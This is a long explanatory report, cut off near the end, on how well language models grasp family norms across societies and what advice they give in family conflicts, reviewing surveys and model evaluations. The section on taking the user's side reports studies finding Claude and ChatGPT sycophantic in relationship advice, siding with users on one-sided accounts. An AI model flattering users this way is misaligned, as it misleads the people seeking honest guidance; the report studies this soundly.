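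Suppose a survey scores people from 0 to 100 on how much say they think parents should have in a child's marriage. The world average is 50, and the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically fall from the average, is 20 points. If 20% of the variation lies between countries, as in the larger of the two estimates, the standard deviation among people in the same country is still about 18 points. An assistant that guesses the average for the user's country will therefore typically be off by about 18 points, compared with 20 if it guesses 50 for everyone.

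Suppose a fairly traditional country averages 59 and a fairly liberal one averages 41. If scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of people in the traditional country fall below the world average of 50. If one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the liberal country will be the more traditional of the two about one time in four. Knowing the country is better than chance and can serve as a starting guess, but a user would have good reason to be annoyed by that guess.

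These figures may understate how much can be inferred about families from their country. When people answer surveys carelessly or misread the questions, their errors count as variation within countries. Fischer and Schwartz considered conformity values, which include honouring parents and elders, the most plausible candidates for a shared national culture. Societies can also differ more sharply in specific rules, such as those on marrying a father's brother's child, than in general values.

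There is more direct evidence about decisions inside the home, though, and it also shows wide variation among couples. Annan and colleagues used a wife's country and about twenty facts about the couple, including their ages, work, wealth and number of children, to predict whether she would report having a say in large purchases. Together, these accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

### Class, age, cities and migration

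Those facts do give some idea of which families depart from the national pattern. With the other facts held equal, wives in the richest fifth of households were 7 percentage points more likely to report a say than wives in the middle fifth, while wives in the poorest fifth were 5 points less likely. Wives who said they earned more than their husbands were 11 points more likely to report a say, and wives in polygamous marriages were about 10 points less likely.

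Wives aged 15 to 19 were 11 points less likely to report having a say than those aged 35 and over. A single survey can't separate generation from stage of life, so this gap doesn't show whether younger generations are becoming more or less equal. A teenage bride may gain influence as she gets older without any change in the norms around her.

After Annan and colleagues accounted for wealth, work and other factors, rural wives were only 1.4 percentage points less likely than urban wives to report a say in household decisions. Cities may still change families indirectly, by making things like work and wealth more available. In Ghana, women with access to financial services such as bank accounts tend to have more say at home, according to the Ghana Statistical Service's *Women Empowerment*.

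On the separate question of sexual and reproductive health, the Ghana News Agency's *Eighty-eight per cent of married women are employed* reports that 29% of married women in the North East Region take part in decisions, compared with 69% in both Greater Accra and Western. The Ga, the original people of Accra, are generally patrilineal, while most people in Western belong to matrilineal Akan groups. Two regions with different traditions of descent therefore had the same figure, while the poorer, more rural North East was 40 points lower.

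Migration can change who makes a household's decisions even when beliefs about who should make them stay the same. In the Kenyan villages, 97% of married men lived with their wives but only 76% of married women lived with their husbands, largely because many men had left to find work. A woman whose husband is away may make most of the daily decisions herself, while his relatives live next door and he keeps in touch by phone.

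The norms of families who move abroad are even harder to infer. People who leave a country are seldom typical of it, and their children grow up with two sets of expectations. Some parents relax their rules after a few years, while others keep the rules they left with, even after relatives at home have dropped them. A woman in Toronto whose parents emigrated from Punjab in 1985 may face stricter rules about marriage than her cousins in Ludhiana.

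## How much do language models know about family norms in different societies?

Language models contain a good deal of information about how people in general expect one another to behave, but much less about how those expectations differ between societies. Most of the evidence concerns norms outside the family.

The largest recent test covers everyday conduct. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The survey, which the same research group had reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and singing, with 10 situations, such as a party or a public park, to make 150 scenarios. People rated how appropriate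 each scenario was from -2.5 to +2.5, and each model estimated the average rating in each society.

Within any one society, the models usually predicted correctly which behaviour people would mind. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates had an average correlation of .83 to .87 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. They were far worse at estimating how one society differs from another.

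### Differences that are too small and often misplaced

Eriksson and colleagues first checked whether the models' estimates differed enough between societies. For each scenario, they calculated how widely the societies' ratings spread around the average, both in the survey and in a model's estimates. On average, the models' spread was less than half the survey's. If people in one country rated kissing in a park at +1 and people in another rated it at -1, a model that shrank differences this much would put the two countries at about +0.5 and -0.5.

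A model could get the size of the differences right but assign them to the wrong countries. The researchers therefore also calculated, for each scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the real ratings across societies. These correlations were low, averaging .23 to .33. If the ratings follow bell curves, a model with a correlation in this range would be right about 57 to 61% of the time when asked which of two random societies is more tolerant of some behaviour, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

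| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Average correlation with the real pattern | Closest match when no society is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | United States |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | United States |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | Australia, then the United States |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | United States |

Some of the mismatch comes from noise in the survey, since a typical average was based on only 54 people's ratings. Correcting for this and for inconsistency in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between .26 and .40. The respondents were also mostly students, with an average age of 28. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings, its correlation with the survey was .30, hardly better than the .28 for the general question. Newer models may do better, but the researchers didn't test Claude Fable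 5.1 or GPT-6, which they used to help prepare the paper.

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation was .62 for kissing on the mouth and .58 for flirting, but only .16 for arguing and .07 for talking. All four models were more accurate about behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours, which would give models more text to learn from.

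None of the 15 behaviours is a duty to a relative, so any conclusion about family norms is indirect. If the researchers are right about written text, a model may have learned more about customs that people debate in public, such as cousin marriage, than about who pays a nephew's school fees. Models could also have learned more about kinship than about manners, because anthropologists have written about Akan inheritance for a century but little about Ghanaian attitudes to headphones. Much of that writing is old, though, so a model that relied on it might describe households as they were several generations ago.

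Some evidence suggests that models are poor at judging how norms have changed over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate acceptability ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with those between two real surveys. They excluded scenarios about headphones, where the change is easy to guess, and 51% of the remaining scenarios had become more acceptable. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right 45% to 50% of the time, so always guessing "more acceptable" would have worked at least as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 62% of the time. This matters for families like the Punjabi one in Toronto, where an assistant would need to distinguish the rules of 1985 from those the cousins follow now.

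### Asking in the local language, or naming no society

The main test used English prompts, but for 16 societies the researchers also repeated 30 of the scenarios in the language of the local survey. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing spread. However, in a further test on Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using each country's own language increased the spread of the models' estimates, but the added spread matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

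Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the real differences between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic. Language is one of the main cultural cues an assistant has, and a message in Arabic narrows down where a user's family might come from. But these results suggest that a model may treat Algerian and Saudi families as much the same.

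When the prompt named no society, each model gave its default profile. In three models, this profile was closest to the answers the same model gave for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to the answers for Australia, with the United States a very close second. But the defaults were not especially close to Americans' actual survey ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness, depending on the model. A model's default may therefore not fit even an American user.

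The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged. The advantage may therefore have little to do with Western bias or what the models know about richer countries.

### Moral values outside the West

A second study is closer to family life because it covered loyalty and respect for authority. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which the psychologist Aliah Zewail and three colleagues published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026, compared models' estimates with the answers of people in 48 countries. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, 90,802 people rated statements about six values (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) from one to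 five. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times per question how the average person in each country would answer, which produced 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. When the non-Western country actually scores higher, these errors understate the difference between the two countries. The models in the everyday-norms test also made societies look too alike.

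Two further checks gave similar results. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the models still underestimated non-Western values when asked in those languages. They also used a different questionnaire in 63 countries, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation. One of the seven is family values, but the reported pattern is for whole moral profiles, so it doesn't show how well the models estimated family values.

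The result needs some caution because people in some countries tend to choose higher numbers on rating scales whatever the question, and a model that missed this habit would seem to underestimate how seriously they take morality. The main survey also ran online, so its respondents may have been better educated or more globally connected than their neighbours. And the three GPT models are older than the ones Eriksson and colleagues tested. Still, a model that underestimates how seriously a Nigerian user takes moral obligations in general may well treat a promise to an aunt as optional.

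### Finding the right word for a relative

A message to a relative often has to start with a kin term, and a model that gets a family's norms right can still get the term wrong. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested this with 25 relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean by asking five open-weight models to write a short birthday greeting or wedding invitation. The prompt stated the relationship exactly. For "father's elder brother", a Hindi message had to use *tau*, not *chacha* (father's younger brother).

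The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72% of its messages, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, in 24%. Two of the models also answered a four-option multiple-choice question about each relationship. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term in 90.67% of 75 cases but produced it in only 36.00% of its attempts at the same cases. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right term 78% of the time.

Pardasani and Singh warn against concluding that GPT-OSS-120B knows the words and fails to use them. The multiple-choice question displays the right answer, and the model doesn't have to spell it, write it in the right script or fit it into a message. They call the difference an "evaluation-format gap". The wrong options also weren't chosen to be similar to the right one, so a model could often pick *tau* without being able to tell it from *chacha*.

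Some failures had little to do with kinship. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all 162 of its Korean messages without Korean script. The scoring program looked for listed spellings, so it could also reject a correct regional word. But in about half the failures, the message contained a different kin term from the researchers' list. For example, GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the message was for a mother's mother.

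This mistake was part of a pattern in Hindi, where the models were on average 43 percentage points more accurate for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. The gap was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B but only 3 for GLM-5.1. In Korean, the average gap was 4 points, which is too small to mean much, because there was an apparent gap of 9 points even in Tamil, which uses the same words for both sides in four of the five pairs the researchers compared.

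The models did even worse on in-laws. Across all five models and three languages, accuracy was 19% on words for a husband's sister and 4% on words for a husband's sister's husband. A woman who has just moved in with her husband's family would need these words and have good reason to worry about getting them wrong.

### Working out who is related to whom

Users often describe relatives indirectly ("my wife's brother's son"), and the assistant has to work out the relationship before it can apply any norm. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models 500 small family puzzles in two versions, one in ordinary English and one that replaced "parent", "sibling" and "married" with invented words defined in the prompt.

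In one puzzle, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is her son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary English, but when the puzzle used invented words, three answered "husband" and one answered "brother-in-law".

Three of the models solved 97% to 98% of the English puzzles without writing out their reasoning. The fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 65%, partly because it often gave answers outside the accepted list, such as "father". With invented words, accuracy fell by 5 percentage points for the strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, and by 36 for Qwen3.8-27B. The gap almost disappeared for the three smaller models when Pashby let them reason for up to 512 tokens (word fragments) before answering.

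Current models are therefore unlikely to have much trouble with ordinary English descriptions of relatives, but families' own words may be riskier. For example, a user might explain that her *mamak* is her mother's brother and then ask for a quick reply to him. Pashby's results suggest that a model answering without reasoning may use such a definition less reliably than the phrase "my mother's brother". This is only a guess, because *mamak* was probably in the model's training data, while the invented words Pashby tested were new to it.

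Pashby's puzzles test reasoning, not knowledge of norms. A model that correctly identifies a woman as someone's aunt may not know what she can ask of that person. The answers were also in English, so a model could solve every puzzle about cousins without distinguishing the cousins a Tamil man may marry from those he must treat as sisters.

### Knowing a custom and using it

Knowing a norm, producing the right word and using both in advice are separate abilities. A January 2025 study of Indian subcultures by Chhikara and colleagues found that models could often describe local customs but struggled to apply them to practical cases. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the distinction still matters when interpreting newer tests.

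Suppose a user in Delhi asks for a Hindi wedding invitation to her mother's brother. In many north Indian families, he brings gifts to the wedding of his sister's child, and inviting him last would be an insult. A model might explain this custom accurately when asked, then address him as *chacha*, a word for a father's brother. Another might correctly call him *mama* but write an invitation better suited to a colleague.

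A third model might get both the custom and the word right. If the user then says that she can't afford to host all her relatives and asks whom to leave out, that model could still suggest leaving out her uncle first because he lives furthest away. None of the 2026 tests would detect this mistake, because they score ratings, kin terms and puzzle answers rather than advice.

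## What do assistants advise when duty to family and personal choice conflict?

When a user's wishes clash with what relatives expect, the leading assistants tend to favour the user's choice. It is much less clear how far their advice departs from what people in the user's country believe, because the study meant to measure this used the wrong survey questions.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as if from users in ten countries. In one, an eldest child has the chance of a career abroad, but the parents are struggling and the younger siblings can't manage alone. In another, the family has begun planning the user's wedding to someone the user feels no connection with. In a third, the user has been married six months, and her husband and both families now expect her to give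 up her job. Another user hates the degree their parents borrowed money to pay for, and another wants to see a therapist against the family's wishes. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

Some prompts were in English and others in the main language of the user's country. Some also included a country label, such as "I am from India". Jeripity Venkata ran the baseline, English without a label, once, for the United States, and ran the other three combinations of language and label for each of the other nine countries. This produced 840 answers, and no model refused.

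Two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and subtracted an "anchor", a number from 1 to 5 meant to represent what people in that country believe. A positive gap was supposed to mean the advice was more individualist than local opinion.

The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The largest gaps were for the wife's career (+1.85), the arranged match (+1.78) and an unhappy marriage that both families want to preserve (+1.44). The gap was slightly negative (-0.26) for a user who thinks a manager has made a bad decision. Among countries, Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85) and Japan had the only negative one (-0.43). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models had learned an outdated stereotype of the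 Japanese as group-minded.

### Survey questions that don't match their labels

The anchors come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and work. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one question, identified by its number. But in the survey's questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions on a different subject.

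| Label in the audit | Dilemmas | What the survey question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (Q71) | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor | How much confidence people have in the government |
| Gender (Q75) | Wife's career | How much confidence people have in universities |
| Divorce (Q45) | Arranged match, unhappy marriage | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Obedience (Q31) | Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative to the authorities | Whether men make better business executives than women |
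| Religion (Q6) | Therapy, missing a religious event | How important religion is in the person's life |

The values suggest that the data behind the numbers are wrong too, not just the numbers. If the "divorce" anchors really measured attitudes to divorce, Indians (2.39) would be slightly more accepting of it than Germans (2.35). On "authority", China has the lowest possible score, while Mexico and Brazil are at or near the top. That ranking would be strange for deference to parents but is familiar for distrust of government. As a check, Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match the dilemmas to survey questions, and it mostly agreed. But GPT-4o chose from the same five variables, so its agreement couldn't show whether they were labelled correctly.

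The scores also don't seem to follow Jeripity Venkata's stated method, which converts each country's average to a 1-to-5 scale using the lowest and highest answers a respondent could give. Under that method, China's score of exactly 1.00 would mean that every Chinese respondent had a great deal of confidence in the government, and Mexico's 5.00 would mean that every Mexican respondent had none. More likely, the conversion gave 1 to the lowest country in some group and 5 to the highest. The group was probably larger than these ten countries, since on three of the five questions their scores include a 1 or a 5 but not both.

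The survey's published counts support this explanation. For US confidence in the government, the stated formula gives about 3.56 using counts from the World Values Survey (2024), but the audit's anchor is 4.10. For German confidence in universities, it gives about 2.30 using counts from the World Values Survey (2023), compared with 2.09 in the audit. These counts are unweighted, but weighting is unlikely to move the US figure by half a point.

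Each gap therefore subtracts a country's position relative to other countries, usually on an unrelated question, from a judge's rating of a piece of text, so it doesn't measure how far the answers are from local family values. Most of the pattern would have appeared even if the models had ignored the user's country. If every answer had received the average score of 3.81, the average gap would still be +0.76, Nigeria would still have the largest gap (about +1.76), and Japan the only negative one (about -0.30).

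The Japanese result comes mostly from anchors of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. No answer can score above 5, so the models could only match the anchor there or appear too collectivist. But the answers to Japanese users averaged 3.68, which is on the individualist side of balanced and almost the same as the average for Chinese users (3.65). Jeripity Venkata also names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but the gaps calculated from the paper's scores and anchors are about +1.2 for Russia and China, compared with +0.8 for India.

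The same survey has questions much closer to these dilemmas, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents and whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. An audit that used these questions could at least compare assistants' advice about ageing parents with respondents' opinions on the same subject.

### What the scores show without the survey

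The judges' scores don't depend on the anchors, so they can still be used to compare how individualist the models' advice was. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives a dilemma's average score. That average was about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged match, 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for the manager. The models therefore gave more individualist advice about marriage than about work.

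However, there was only one prompt per topic, so the wording could explain much of this. The user with the bad manager mentions that speaking up could seriously damage their career, so advice to be careful might reflect deference to authority or simply concern for the user's salary.

DeepSeek-V3 also scored how strongly each answer promoted personal autonomy. The averages were 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini, close to the maximum of 5. This is the strongest evidence in the audit that the models favour individual choice, but it relies on DeepSeek-V3 alone because the autonomy scores Llama gave barely varied.

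A similar score for family orientation is harder to interpret. The judges' instructions define 1 as collectivist and 5 as individualist but don't specify whether this applies to the family score. The average family score of 2.77 could therefore mean that the advice slightly favoured family duty or slightly neglected it.

The scores also show how the advice changed with the user's country and language. The English prompts with no country label averaged 4.23.

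| User's country | Local language, no label | Local language, with label | English, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

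Adding "I am from India" to an English prompt lowered the average score by more than a point, leaving it almost exactly balanced. The German label raised it slightly. The models clearly adjust their advice to a named country, but the scores don't measure whether they adjust it correctly.

The judges knew each user's country, so they may have read the same words differently for an Indian and an American. The unlabelled prompts for Nigeria and the United States were identical, and the answers scored 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have made little difference for Nigeria. It might have mattered more for India.

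Compared with the English baseline, the country label lowered Gemini's scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, GPT-5.4's by 0.6 and Claude's by 0.5. These estimates are rough because each model gave only ten baseline answers, and the true effect on Claude could be zero. Jeripity Venkata describes GPT-5.4's response to the label as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user against the evidence. But the country a user names is itself evidence, though rather weak evidence about any one family.

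Language had less effect. When both the English and local-language prompts named the country, Claude's answers were 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's were 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's were 0.09 points more individualist, which could easily be chance. After a standard correction for three tests, Gemini's result would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline. Some of these small differences may also come from awkward translations, because the non-English prompts were produced with Google Translate.

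### Does asking in another language change a model's values?

Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang reported a larger language effect in 2025. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, they asked OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in English and Chinese. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose pairs of overlapping circles to represent closeness to family, friends, relatives and colleagues. Both models' answers put more weight on the group in Chinese than in English. GPT also chose an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

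Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 items each and were run on only two models. They tested eight models on 30 to 60 items per experiment and found no consistent effect of language. Language affected GPT in two experiments and ERNIE in one. In their repeat of the task with the circles, only ERNIE's choices changed with the language.

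But their experiments weren't exact repeats. Lu's team hadn't released its test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, and they also made the models justify each answer. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu's team had found that a similar instruction made English answers more like Chinese ones, so this could have hidden a real effect of language. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined the reply because it didn't fundamentally challenge the conclusions. Language can probably shift some models on some questions, but not reliably. The small and opposite shifts in Jeripity Venkata's scores fit this.

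Researchers also disagree about whether it matters where a model was made. In a short workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently prioritise "Autonomy" while Chinese models favour "Harmony". They attribute the difference to the training text and later human feedback. Sun and Wang also compared Chinese and Western models but found no overall difference. The studies used different tasks, so they could both be right. Ranking abstract values is also a different task from advising a woman on whether to leave her husband.

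Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, recounts in Asia Times that a friend asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in fluent Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin considered this advice American because Indonesians tend to give more weight to family consensus and harmony.

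The conversation prompted research that Barkin published in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*. In the tests Barkin describes, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were asked in English and Indonesian about ideas such as education, responsibility and *malu*, a word usually translated as "shame". The tests weren't about family disputes, but an Indonesian may feel *malu* when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models' definitions of the word included this social side. But when it merely appeared in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion for the person to manage, for example by building confidence.

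Barkin's essay gives no counts, so it can't show how often this happens, but it is a good example of a model failing to apply a concept it has learned. An Indonesian user who writes that a divorce would make her parents feel *malu* is describing their standing among relatives and neighbours, so advice about their self-esteem wouldn't address her concern.

### Choosing between two accepted duties

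Most of these studies treat advice as a choice between the individual and the group, but many family conflicts are between two duties that the same relatives would recognise. For example, a man may owe his parents care and his children an education, but have money for only one.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, built dilemmas with this structure from 257,609 rules of thumb for behaviour in China. A program searched for pairs of rules on similar topics that were likely to contradict each other. It might pair a rule that grown children should live near ageing parents with one that young people should go wherever their work is most useful. For each pair, a language model then wrote five situations in which obeying one rule meant compromising the other. The resulting 404,505 dilemmas each have three answers, one based on each rule and one distractor.

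The researchers gave 10,998 of these dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models disagreed on 7,191 of them, or 65%. One dissenting model was enough to count as a disagreement, so the rate would be about 65% even if every model independently picked the most common answer 94% of the time. The models chose the two rule-based answers about equally often overall, which is more informative than the disagreement rate because it suggests that the dilemmas were real conflicts without an obvious solution.

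Wu and colleagues organised the collection around the government's "core socialist values", and 71,411 of the candidate rules came from English-language collections that a model had filtered for suitability, so it isn't a record of what Chinese families believe. But the method could help test family advice, because it doesn't require the choice to be between duty and freedom. A researcher could use it to see whether a model's advice favours parents over siblings, or someone who is ill over someone who is owed money.

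### Taking the user's side

In real conversations, an assistant usually hears about a family conflict from only one of the people in it. Its advice may favour the user simply because the user is the one asking.

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in its April 2026 study of how Claude gives personal guidance. An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude pushed back when it should, held its position under pressure, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. It also sometimes read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when users asked it to.

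Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. But the extra pushback explains very little of the high sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If pushback makes sycophancy nine percentage points more likely, pushback in an extra 6% of conversations would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Something else about these conversations must matter more, and an obvious candidate is that Claude hears only one side. Anthropic suggests that pushback and one-sided accounts combine to make it harder to stay neutral.

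Anthropic then trained later models on invented relationship problems that included the kinds of pushback it had seen. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already given in. But Anthropic chose those conversations because earlier models had failed in them, which may have made the older models look worse than they usually are. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

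OpenAI has found related problems. Faisal, citing a November 2026 New York Times report on an internal document, says the company's model behavior team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice. The team warned that ChatGPT could inflame a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as "Will he love me again?" The report includes no rates, so nobody can compare ChatGPT with Claude on this. OpenAI told the Times it was working with mental-health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions.

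Siding with the user and favouring individual choice are different tendencies, but they often lead to the same advice. Whether they do depends on who is writing and what that person wants.

| The user | An assistant that sides with the user | An assistant that favours individual independence |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter who wants to refuse the man her parents have proposed | Supports refusing | Supports refusing |
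| A father who wants his daughter to accept the man | Helps him persuade her | Tells him the decision is hers |
| A son who wants to turn down a job abroad to look after his parents, though his friends object | Supports staying | Encourages him to think about going |

Nearly all of Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas resemble the daughter's. The user hates the degree, wants to keep the job or feels nothing for the proposed spouse, and the relatives object. None is told by the relative applying the pressure, or by a user who wants to do what the family asks while someone else urges independence. We would therefore expect high autonomy scores both from a model that favors independence and from one that agrees with the user.

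Rewriting each dilemma from the other person's side could show whether a model is siding with the user or favouring individual choice. If it tells the wife to keep her job and then tells the husband he is right to want her at home, it is siding with the user. If it tells both of them that the decision is hers, it is favouring individual choice, which may or may not be a fault. A couple interviewed by the Times partly avoid one-sided advice by using ChatGPT together to mediate their arguments, so that it has both accounts.

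The user in Ghana whose uncle objects to a job abroad is also in the daughter's position. An assistant with either tendency would probably encourage the user to go, but the sycophantic one might add that the uncle is controlling, based only on the word "can't".

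## When should an assistant infer a family's norms, and when should it ask?

If a user writes "My uncle says I can't take the job" and the assistant concludes that the uncle is controlling, it has made a guess it could have checked with one question. Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change what the assistant writes and a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. How much the assistant still needs to ask depends on the cultural cues in the conversation, some of which are much more informative than others.

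### What each cue reveals

The cues below run from the most to the least informative about a single household.

| Cue | Example | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own account | "He paid my fees, so we always ask him first" | This uncle's standing, as the user sees it | Whether other relatives agree |
| A kin term | *wɔfa* | He is the mother's brother, and the family probably speaks Twi | Whether he still has his customary say |
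| A stated country or religion | "I'm in Ghana", "we're Muslim" | Which laws probably apply, and some formal rules | The descent rule, and what this family does |
| Language | A message in Arabic | A group of possible countries | Which country, and which customs |
| A personal name | Kwame | Perhaps the parents' background | Almost everything about the household |

The user's account comes first because it is the only cue about this particular uncle. It is one-sided, but it can include facts an outsider couldn't infer, such as a quarrel ten years ago that ended his influence.

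Kin terms in the family's own language come next. From *wɔfa*, an assistant can infer that the uncle is a mother's brother and that the family is probably Akan, neither of which it could infer from "uncle". This ranking is based on what the words mean, not on experiments. A family's country is less specific evidence, because most of the variation in people's values is within countries. Its religion may settle a formal point, such as who acts as a bride's guardian, without showing whose feelings a blunt message would hurt.

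The language of a request is an even weaker cue to a family's norms. Earlier work cited in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a paper on interpersonal advice, found that changing a prompt's language or cultural framing brought models' answers only a little closer to people's survey answers. Names are the weakest cue. Kwame is an Akan name for a boy born on a Saturday, but African American parents have chosen it too, and a woman's surname may come from her husband's family.

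A more informative cue should override a less informative one. If Kwame writes that nobody in his family has ever asked this uncle's permission for anything, it no longer matters what most Akan families do.

### How much a name changes the answer

Models react to users' names, although names reveal little. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They asked several models questions about food, clothing and traditions, with and without "My name is ..." in the prompt, and used another model to check whether the suggestions favoured the name's country. Adding a name raised the share of answers favouring that country from about 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from about 6% to 10% for traditions.

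Most answers therefore showed no obvious change, but the effect was uneven. For names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, between 20% and 35% of answers showed a change. Names common to several countries had less effect, and the models tended to favour one of those countries. Answers to a user named Ali leaned towards Türkiye about 7% of the time, Iran 5%, Morocco 3% and Egypt 2%.

Pawar and colleagues also asked models where each name came from, first allowing several guesses and then only one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models included Canada among several guesses but chose another country, usually the United States, when they had to pick one. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, so that is a sensible guess about a man named Mark. But an assistant that always acts on its best guess will treat nearly every Canadian as an American. It could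 also treat every Ewe user in Ghana as Akan, because the Akan are the country's largest group.

The form of a cue can matter as well as its content. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same facts about a user's age, gender or race through names, direct statements or earlier conversations. Direct statements produced the largest differences between groups. In one health example, Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" when it had no information about the user, but "no" to everyone who stated their gender with "I am". It answered "yes" to everyone when earlier conversations were the only clue to gender.

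The finding concerns American demographic groups, not family traditions, but it affects how to read tests that use country labels. Few people begin a request with "I am from India", so an assistant may adjust its advice less in ordinary use than in such a test. But *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it.

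Models can also infer where a user is from and then fail to use that information in their answers. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) put cues such as a French shop or phone number into conversations, then asked about a picture of an object such as a thermometer. The best models named the right country about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. They were much less reliable at answering in that country's units, unless the prompt told them to work out the user's background first.

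When a model chooses units of measurement, applying its guess about the user's country inconsistently is simply a fault, because each country in the test has a standard unit for each measurement. A model that applied the guess more consistently would get more temperatures right, but it might also be wrong about more families' norms, which have no such standard.

### When is a question worth asking?

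*Value of Information* (2026) applies a rule from decision theory to assistants: an assistant should ask when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the burden of asking. Made-up numbers for the uncle request show how this works.

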